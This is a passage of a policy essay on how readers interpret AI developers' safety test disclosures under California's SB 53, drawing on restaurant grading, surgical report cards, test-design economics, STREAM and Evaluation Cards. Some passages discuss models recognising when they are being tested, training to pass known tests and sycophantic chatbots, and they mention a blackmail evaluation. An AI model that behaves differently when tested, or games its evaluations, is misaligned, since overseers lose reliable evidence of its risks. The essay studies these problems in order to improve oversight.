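The cards also seem to have changed the grading. Earlier scores had followed a smooth curve, but after 1998 a large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie think this most likely happened because inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. These inspectors worked for the county and had no obvious stake in the result. An AI developer that tests its own model against a capability threshold has a much larger stake, so readers should be wary of results that fall just on the side of the threshold that favors the developer.

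Scores can also rise because the scoring rules change. When the county dropped a subjective part of the inspection in July 1997, before it introduced the cards, average scores rose by about 8 points, nearly twice the effect of mandatory posting. Jin and Leslie presume that this change made no kitchen cleaner.

### The disputed health benefit

Higher scores alone couldn't prove that restaurants had improved, because inspectors may have become more lenient. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital records and estimated that mandatory cards reduced admissions for food-related illness by 20%. This became one of the best-known successes of disclosure policy. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grading. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that people cited the illness figure in 61% of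 the policy debates they identified.

Ho and colleagues found that the evidence didn't support the figure. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and saw that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the cards were introduced. Illness in Los Angeles was already falling from a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their restaurant grading, they found nearly identical "effects".

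In a reply defending their conclusion, Jin and Leslie (2019) reported that illness fell markedly in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but conceded that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. The comparison within Southern California is more convincing because the outbreak hit the south, so the health benefit now looks doubtful. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers read the cards and acted on them still stands.

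The dispute suggests that the effects of SB 53, California's AI law, will be hard to measure. Jin and Leslie had thousands of restaurants, random inspection dates and hospital records, but it took until 2019, 16 years after they published their paper, for someone to show that a regional outbreak could explain their most important result. SB 53 covers a handful of companies, took effect statewide on the same day, and concerns disasters that may never happen.

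### Surgeons' report cards

Report cards for heart surgery publish patient outcomes so that people can choose a better hospital. They also give hospitals and surgeons a reason to avoid patients who are likely to die. For example, if a surgeon treats 80 routine patients with a 1% risk of death and 20 very sick patients with a 10% risk, the expected death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away ten of the very sick patients, the rate falls to 2.0%, even though the surgeon's skill hasn't changed and ten people don't get their operation.

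Ho and colleagues summarize a 2003 study by Dranove and colleagues as finding that cardiac surgery report cards caused a net loss to society because hospitals selected which patients to treat. Erlei and colleagues note that report cards also influenced patients' choices, so the policy had some of its intended effect. But patients can't benefit much from a better-informed choice if the best surgeons won't treat them.

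The hospital evidence of a distorted measure is stronger than the complaints about self-driving cars on easy roads, because economists studied the effects on patients as well as the incentive. It applies only partly to AI. A developer that chooses an easy test may miss a danger, but it doesn't turn away anyone who needs help. Adjusting for difficulty is also harder for AI, because a developer may not disclose how hard it tried to make its model misbehave, whereas hospitals record much of what makes a patient risky.

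Readers' responses to other public ratings have often been modest. Ho and colleagues cite research in which nursing-home report cards had a minimal effect in leading patients to choose better homes, and a study in which school grades affected house prices only temporarily.

### Warnings that people notice but don't act on

Readers can also understand a warning without changing what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that agreed too readily with its users. The researchers divided 2,610 people into four groups, one with no label and three with increasingly explicit ones. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no significant effect on how people saw it. More explicit labels made people trust it slightly less, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and made them less inclined to use it again, but had little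 effect on how much its advice swayed them.

This is closer to AI safety than choosing a loan-approval system, since developers test for excessive agreement. It also suggests that a survey could overstate the effect of a disclosure, because a reader might say that a system card made a model seem less trustworthy and then rely on the model as much as before.

The way a disclosure is presented can affect how people respond to it. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on the site reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A later alert, shown only for restaurants with poor scores, reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. The alert used the same cutoff as before, so it mostly made existing information harder to miss. A 200-page system card makes the information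 in it easier to miss.

Even a simple rating may mislead people about what it measures. Kim and Martin wrote in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?* (2021) that little was known about what consumers learn from regulators' ratings, although they are common in many industries. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels certifying AI as trustworthy increased users' trust and another that found no evidence of an increase.

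### Untested questions about AI safety results

None of these experiments gave people a system card, a risk report or the result of a test for catastrophic risk. They don't show whether a lawmaker would read a high hacking score as a sign of a dangerous model or of careful testing, or whether an investor would notice that a biological weapons test was missing. The share-price movements after Claude Mythos Preview don't show this either, given all the other news at the time.

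In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) studied a group closer to the professional readers of such results. They interviewed 12 people who build, evaluate or make policy on AI, and asked what information they needed to interpret a test. They then built a tool that displays results differently for researchers and policy readers. The interviews don't show whether people would draw better conclusions with the information they asked for, and the team has not yet tested how well people can use the tool.

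The same project shows why even an expert may struggle. Among about 100,000 published results, mostly from general tests of ability, 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring method lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so a reader usually can't check a developer's figure against someone else's. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time.

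*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) gave people either a short card or a more descriptive report about an AI system, such as facial recognition at a supermarket checkout. Participants in the role of a developer then had to write to an ethics committee recommending for or against its use. Researchers could test safety disclosures directly in a similar way, without much difficulty, using a system card for an invented model. One group would read that the model solved 26 of 40 hacking exercises, another would read the same result with an explanation of the capability threshold, and a third would get a card that left the test out. Each group would then estimate the risk and decide whether to release the model.

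A fourth group could read that the developer had spent a month trying to make the model succeed. If this group rated the model as more dangerous than did people who read that the same score came from a single day of testing, they would be penalizing the developer for thoroughness, since a longer search makes it less likely that more dangerous abilities remain hidden. Members of the public would be easy to recruit for such a study, but regulators would be much harder to recruit because few officials read these documents as part of their job, and those who do may already have strong views about the companies that write them.

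## What the choice of published tests signals

A reader can learn something from seeing a biological weapons test in a system card, even before looking at the score. The developer may have run the test because it was worried about the model, or published it because the result was reassuring. The first explanation suggests a higher risk than the second, so what the reader should conclude depends on why developers publish tests.

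Most evidence on what developers choose to report comes from documents they published voluntarily, before SB 53 took effect. Audits of these documents therefore can't show the effect of a legal duty to disclose.

### Inferring a developer's concerns

Suppose that 10 of every 100 developers seriously worry that their new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Readers don't know which developers these are, but they can see whether each developer's system card includes a test for this ability.

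Suppose 10 of 100 developers are worried. If worried developers publish the test 90% of the time and others 30% of the time, 9 worried developers and 27 others will publish it. A reader who finds the test should therefore raise the probability that the developer is worried from 10% to 9 in 36, or 25%. Only one of the 64 developers that don't publish it is worried, so a missing test is reassuring.

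Now suppose that worried developers tend to hide the test, publishing it 20% of the time compared with 60% for the others. Then 2 worried developers and 54 others publish it, so finding the test lowers the probability that a developer is worried to about 4%. Of the 44 developers who don't publish it, 8 are worried, so a missing test raises the probability to about 18%.

In both cases, the reader applies the same rule:

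odds after seeing the test = odds before × (share of worried developers who publish ÷ share of others who publish).

The odds start at 1 to 9. The ratio is 3 in the first case and one-third in the second.

| Assumption about developers | Worried developers who publish | Others who publish | Chance of concern if the test is there | Chance of concern if it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
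| Worried developers test more | 90% | 30% | 25% | 2% |
| Worried developers hide the test | 20% | 60% | 4% | 18% |
| Either of the above, equally likely | 55% | 45% | 12% | 8% |
| Everyone must publish, and everyone does | 100% | 100% | 10% | Never happens |
| Everyone must publish, but a few don't | 95% | 99% | 10% | 36% |

A reader who has no idea which motive is more common learns very little, as the third row shows. Readers with firm views about a company will learn more, but they may draw opposite conclusions. Anthropic's blackmail test could reasonably have alarmed one reader and reassured another before either saw the result.

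When every developer must publish the test, readers can't infer from its publication whether a developer was worried, so they can learn only from the result. But a missing test becomes very informative if worried developers are more likely to break the rule. In the last row, 5% of worried developers and 1% of the others fail to publish, and a missing test raises the probability that a developer is worried to 36%.

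SB 53 creates this situation only for tests that a developer has promised in its safety framework, so a reader who finds a test missing should check the framework first. Even then, readers may disagree about whether the developer made a promise, as they did over OpenAI's missing loss-of-control tier. The first three rows still apply to tests outside the framework.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure depends more on a developer's habits than on its models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Anyone can download and run these models, and most are probably too small for SB 53 to cover. Almost all had a model card, and 75% of them had fields specifically about safety. The number of safety-related keywords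 in a card varied by developer but had almost no relationship to the model's download count.

Keyword counts are a crude measure, because a card can mention biological weapons without reporting a test. But if company habits matter this much, a reader will usually learn more by comparing a developer's new card with its previous ones than with a rival's. If a developer drops a test it has always published, it should explain why. The reason may be innocent, such as every recent model getting a perfect score.

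### Why sellers prefer simple tests

A developer also chooses how hard a test is. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied a seller that picks a test, sees the result and then decides whether to publish it. Every test sometimes fails to produce a publishable result. Buyers can't tell this apart from a bad result that the seller is hiding, and they learn which test the seller used only if it publishes the result.

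Suppose a developer's AI model is equally likely to be worth 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 to buyers. One test reveals the exact value half the time and otherwise produces no result. Another reveals it 80% of the time. If buyers expect the developer to use the less reliable test, they will pay about 51 for a model with no published result, because there is a good chance that the test failed.

The developer can then earn more by secretly using the more reliable test. It publishes any result of 60 or more, gets 51 otherwise, and earns about 65 on average. Once buyers realize this, they cut their offer for an unpublished result to about 42. The developer now earns 60 on average, the same as the average value of its model, and can't gain by switching back.

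DeMarzo and colleagues prove that the seller generally ends up with the test that makes buyers pay the least when no result is disclosed. They call this the minimum principle. It favors more accurate and more reliable tests, but only up to a point.

The developer in the example could instead use a pass/fail version of the reliable test, in which any model worth 60 or more passes. Buyers would pay 80 for a model that passed, the average of 60, 80 and 100. They would still pay 42 for a model with no published result, because the developer would hide the same results as before. Its average return would still be 60, so it has no reason to pay for more detail about models that pass. If the pass/fail test is cheaper or more reliable, the developer will prefer it.

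The pass mark also tends to be too low. If it were 80 instead of 60, buyers would pay 90 for a model that passed and about 46 for any other. A model worth 60 would sell for 14 too little instead of 20 too much, and prices would be more accurate overall by DeMarzo and colleagues' measure. But a developer wouldn't choose the higher mark voluntarily, because the developer would earn only about 57 if buyers kept paying 42 for silence. DeMarzo and colleagues therefore conclude that a regulator could make prices more informative by setting a minimum standard.

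### How well this fits AI developers

Developers sometimes report little more than a pass or fail. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic disclosed whether its Claude 3 and 3.5 models had crossed its capability thresholds, while OpenAI published raw scores for o1. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was following the logic of the economic model, because a threshold result is also easier to explain and reveals less to people who might misuse the AI model.

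The assumption that buyers can't see which test a seller ran fits AI well, at least for tests that a developer hasn't promised in its framework. The assumption that a seller can credibly claim to have no result also fits well, because an evaluation may crash, run out of time before the release, or produce something the team doesn't trust.

The assumption that the seller knows nothing before it tests fits AI developers less well. A developer has watched its model throughout training and has usually tested the previous one. DeMarzo and colleagues briefly consider a seller with some private information, in an example with two types of seller. When the two types behave differently, the seller with bad news chooses an easy test, and the seller with good news chooses one hard enough that the other wouldn't want to copy it. The difficulty of the test then reveals what the seller already believed.

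By this logic, a developer that gives outside experts a month to make its model misbehave shows confidence in it, and one that runs an easy multiple-choice test may be hiding doubts. But this is only one possible outcome in a simple example. A developer might also choose an easy test because it has few staff or doesn't care much about the risk.

Sellers choose an even easier test if a bad result would hurt them more than a comparably good one would help, as is probably true of many catastrophic-risk tests. They choose harder tests when buyers disproportionately reward an excellent result. This may better describe how developers approach tests of hacking or programming ability.

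DeMarzo and colleagues leave open what happens when a seller can take several tests and publish only some of them. This is a serious gap for AI because a system card typically contains dozens of results. A developer could publish 30 good results and omit two bad ones, and the card would still look thorough.

A duty to publish would also remove the pressure that leads sellers to choose informative tests. In this theory, secretly switching to a more informative test benefits a seller only because the seller can hide a bad result. If buyers always knew which test a seller had taken, the seller would be indifferent between tests. A law that makes developers publish their results without setting standards for the tests could therefore make the tests less informative.

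### Tests before and after safeguards

When a developer chooses which version of its model to test, it also affects what the test measures. A low hacking score with the safeguards on could mean that the model is bad at hacking or that the safeguards work well. A high score with the safeguards off doesn't show whether customers can use the ability.

Bowen and colleagues argue, including in the position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), that developers should always report both kinds of test because the right precautions depend on both the model's capabilities and its safeguards. A capable model with strong safeguards may be safe to offer through the developer's own servers, but the developer must protect it from theft. A weak model with poor safeguards may do little harm now, but the same safeguards would be inadequate for its successor.

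They demonstrated this on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
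| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 45% | Below 15% |

Readers need both the knowledge and the compliance results to single out GPT-4o as the most worrying product. If they saw only the knowledge results, o1 and GPT-4o would look equally dangerous. The compliance results alone would make o1 look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although a thief who removed the safeguards from o1 would get a much more knowledgeable model.

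We can learn little about today's models from the demonstration, which Bowen and colleagues describe as a proof of concept. They set the thresholds between high and low risk at 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and call both figures arbitrary. With a knowledge threshold of 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have counted as highly capable. Answering chemistry questions is also very different from making a weapon.

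At the time, developers' reports differed widely. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had published both kinds of test for o1. Anthropic had reported only on versions of its models that rarely refused requests, and Google only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards. Meta had said only that it hadn't detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of R1.

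By November 2025, reporting had improved somewhat at the leading companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared how eight developers described their elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do. Anthropic reported using "helpful-only" versions, which don't refuse requests, in its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI wrote that it had used such versions where relevant, but didn't specify which tests. Five of the eight developers, all except Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mentioned no elicitation methods.

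The same comparison shows how much the number of attempts can vary. OpenAI allowed GPT-5 12 attempts at some hacking challenges, while Google DeepMind allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, and one success is enough. It will solve the challenge 72% of the time with 12 attempts and 99% of the time with 50. Two developers could therefore report very different scores for identical models on the same exercises.

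SB 53 doesn't specify which version of a model to test. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, is more demanding. Signatories' reports to the AI Office must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have fully brought out the model's abilities.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

Readers could interpret a test more easily if developers described it properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a voluntary reporting standard from August 2025, sets out what a proper description of a question-and-answer test of chemical and biological abilities should include. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and nonprofits.

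The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat the test addresses, how the test works, how the developer elicited the model's abilities, how well the model did, how people did on the same test, and how the developer interpreted the results. For example, the developer should name the exact version it tested and say which safeguards were active. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it, and nothing otherwise.

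STREAM also asks what score would count as evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the developer decided this before running the test. In an invented example, a developer records in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skills, while a higher score would require more testing. If a developer has to commit to a threshold, it can't quietly change it after seeing the score. It can still choose a lenient threshold, but readers can see that choice and object.

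Some details could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave these out of the public report if they show them to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then vouches for them.

### What an audit of three system cards found

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed available.

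Together, the reports at least partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria in the tally. No report satisfied the other seven. For instance, none included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The description of any single test was usually much less complete than the combined total suggests. The best description for o3 at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

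These omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology labs, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between good models, so a reader who saw only OpenAI's scores could conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at these problems.

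SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it. The result still shows how much a developer's choice of test format can affect a model's apparent risk, whether or not the developer intends it.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests. On the other three, the scores were close enough that the differences could be due to chance. On one of the six tests, though, the experts took a harder version than the model did. Readers of the original report would have learned that Gemini had improved, but not that it answered such questions about as well as an expert.

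The audit covers only three reports and one kind of risk, and scoring them required judgment. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, and the team sent its assessments to the companies for comment. Reed and colleagues thought that reporting had generally become more detailed, so current system cards may do better.

### What Evaluation Cards add

STREAM applies to the tests in one document. Evaluation Cards, the project that interviewed 12 professional readers of test results, combines results about a model from many sources. For each result, it shows whether readers have enough information to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it can be compared with other results.

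The same test name can cover different measurements. Reuel and colleagues found that three organizations had reported scores for GPT-5 on a single mathematics test, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Someone could make GPT-5 look much better or worse against a rival by choosing which score to cite. The project therefore traces each score to a particular test, part of the test and scoring method.

Developers documented their own results especially badly. In 180 cases where a developer and an outside party both reported results for the same model and test, the outside parties gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers gave none. Most of these tests measure general ability. Developers may take more care over tests for catastrophic risk, but the STREAM audit suggests that they leave out a lot there too.

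Reuel and colleagues chose not to grade developers or rank them by completeness. They worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents good documentation as proof of good testing. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can satisfy the STREAM standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

### Why neither can find a missing test

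Neither STREAM nor Evaluation Cards can show that a developer ran a test and didn't publish it. A developer could improve its apparent record by leaving tests out. If it satisfies 60% of the STREAM criteria for each of four tests and 20% for a fifth, its average is 52%. Dropping the fifth test from the report raises the average to 60%.

A public registry of planned tests, like those for clinical trials, would help more. Evaluation Cards have a field for a link to a test's registration, but that field was empty in all of the project's data. Reuel and colleagues plan to connect the cards to registration systems once those exist.

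A reviewer working inside the developer could also find unpublished tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes options for what such a reviewer might publish, from nothing to detailed, continuing reports. In one option, the developer gets a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, but the reviewer controls the report. The reviewer could then at least tell the public that the developer had withheld test results, without describing them. If the whole review were secret, readers would be no better off.

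### A legal list of required tests

The law could avoid many of these problems by naming the tests that every large developer must run and publish. Readers would notice if a result was missing. They wouldn't need to guess why a developer had chosen a test, and they could compare developers directly. A careful developer would also no longer look unusually dangerous just because it alone had published an alarming test.

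The list would have to specify each test's format, the version of the model, its tools and the number of attempts, as well as the test's name. If a law had required a virology test in 2025 without these details, OpenAI could have complied by reporting that o3 and o1 both scored 59%. The rules could also set a minimum pass mark, as DeMarzo and colleagues recommend for sellers in general.

But a developer that knows the exact test in advance can prepare its model for it. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 8 of them but also wrongly flags 9 of the 90 safe ones. A model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, down from 10%. If developers then train their models on similar questions, and the test catches only 2 of the dangerous models, 8 dangerous models pass instead of 2. The chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to 9%, so a pass is almost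 worthless as evidence of safety.

McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that recognized the official laboratory emissions test and reduced emissions only during it. An AI developer's test results could also be misleading without deliberate cheating. Its engineers might keep working on whatever the official test measured until the score improved, and some models can recognize a test without anyone designing them to.

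Keeping the questions secret would make such preparation harder, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. Anthropic's Claude 4 report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues couldn't tell from the description whether it measured recall of facts or planning. They suggest publishing one example question with the dangerous details removed, which would help readers understand the test much better without revealing the other questions.

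A fixed list would also miss dangers that nobody had thought of when lawmakers wrote it. Anthropic's blackmail result came from a kind of assessment the company was trying for the first time, so no existing list would have required it. Listed tests also become less informative as models improve. Claude Mythos Preview solved the public hacking set completely, so a law that still required it would produce perfect scores and little information. Developers with limited staff might do the required tests first and never get to the exploratory ones. Few readers would be suspicious if those developers published nothing beyond the list.

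The EU's Code tries to avoid this by specifying which risks to test for, rather than which tests to use. For each risk, signatories must use "state-of-the-art" evaluations and include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behavior. The European Commission also requires them to send the AI Office all the relevant results, along with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random sampling prevents developers from picking only flattering examples, and an expert can tell from the samples whether a test was too easy.

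This approach leaves room for new tests, but "state-of-the-art" is open to interpretation, and two developers can still publish summaries that readers can't compare. Signing the Code is also weak evidence that a developer takes safety seriously, since CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that signatories have less administrative work than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

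The Code's provisions on outside testing may do more to expose omitted tests. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to an existing one, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to it after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator can therefore run a test that the developer left out and publish the result, although the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators.

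A short list of required tests could work alongside this kind of open-ended testing. The required tests would give readers a few comparable results, and outsiders would look for problems those tests missed. To make it harder for developers to train models for the tests, an independent body could keep a large pool of questions, choose some at random after the model is finished, and replace those that have become too easy. SB 53 does not assign this work to any California agency.
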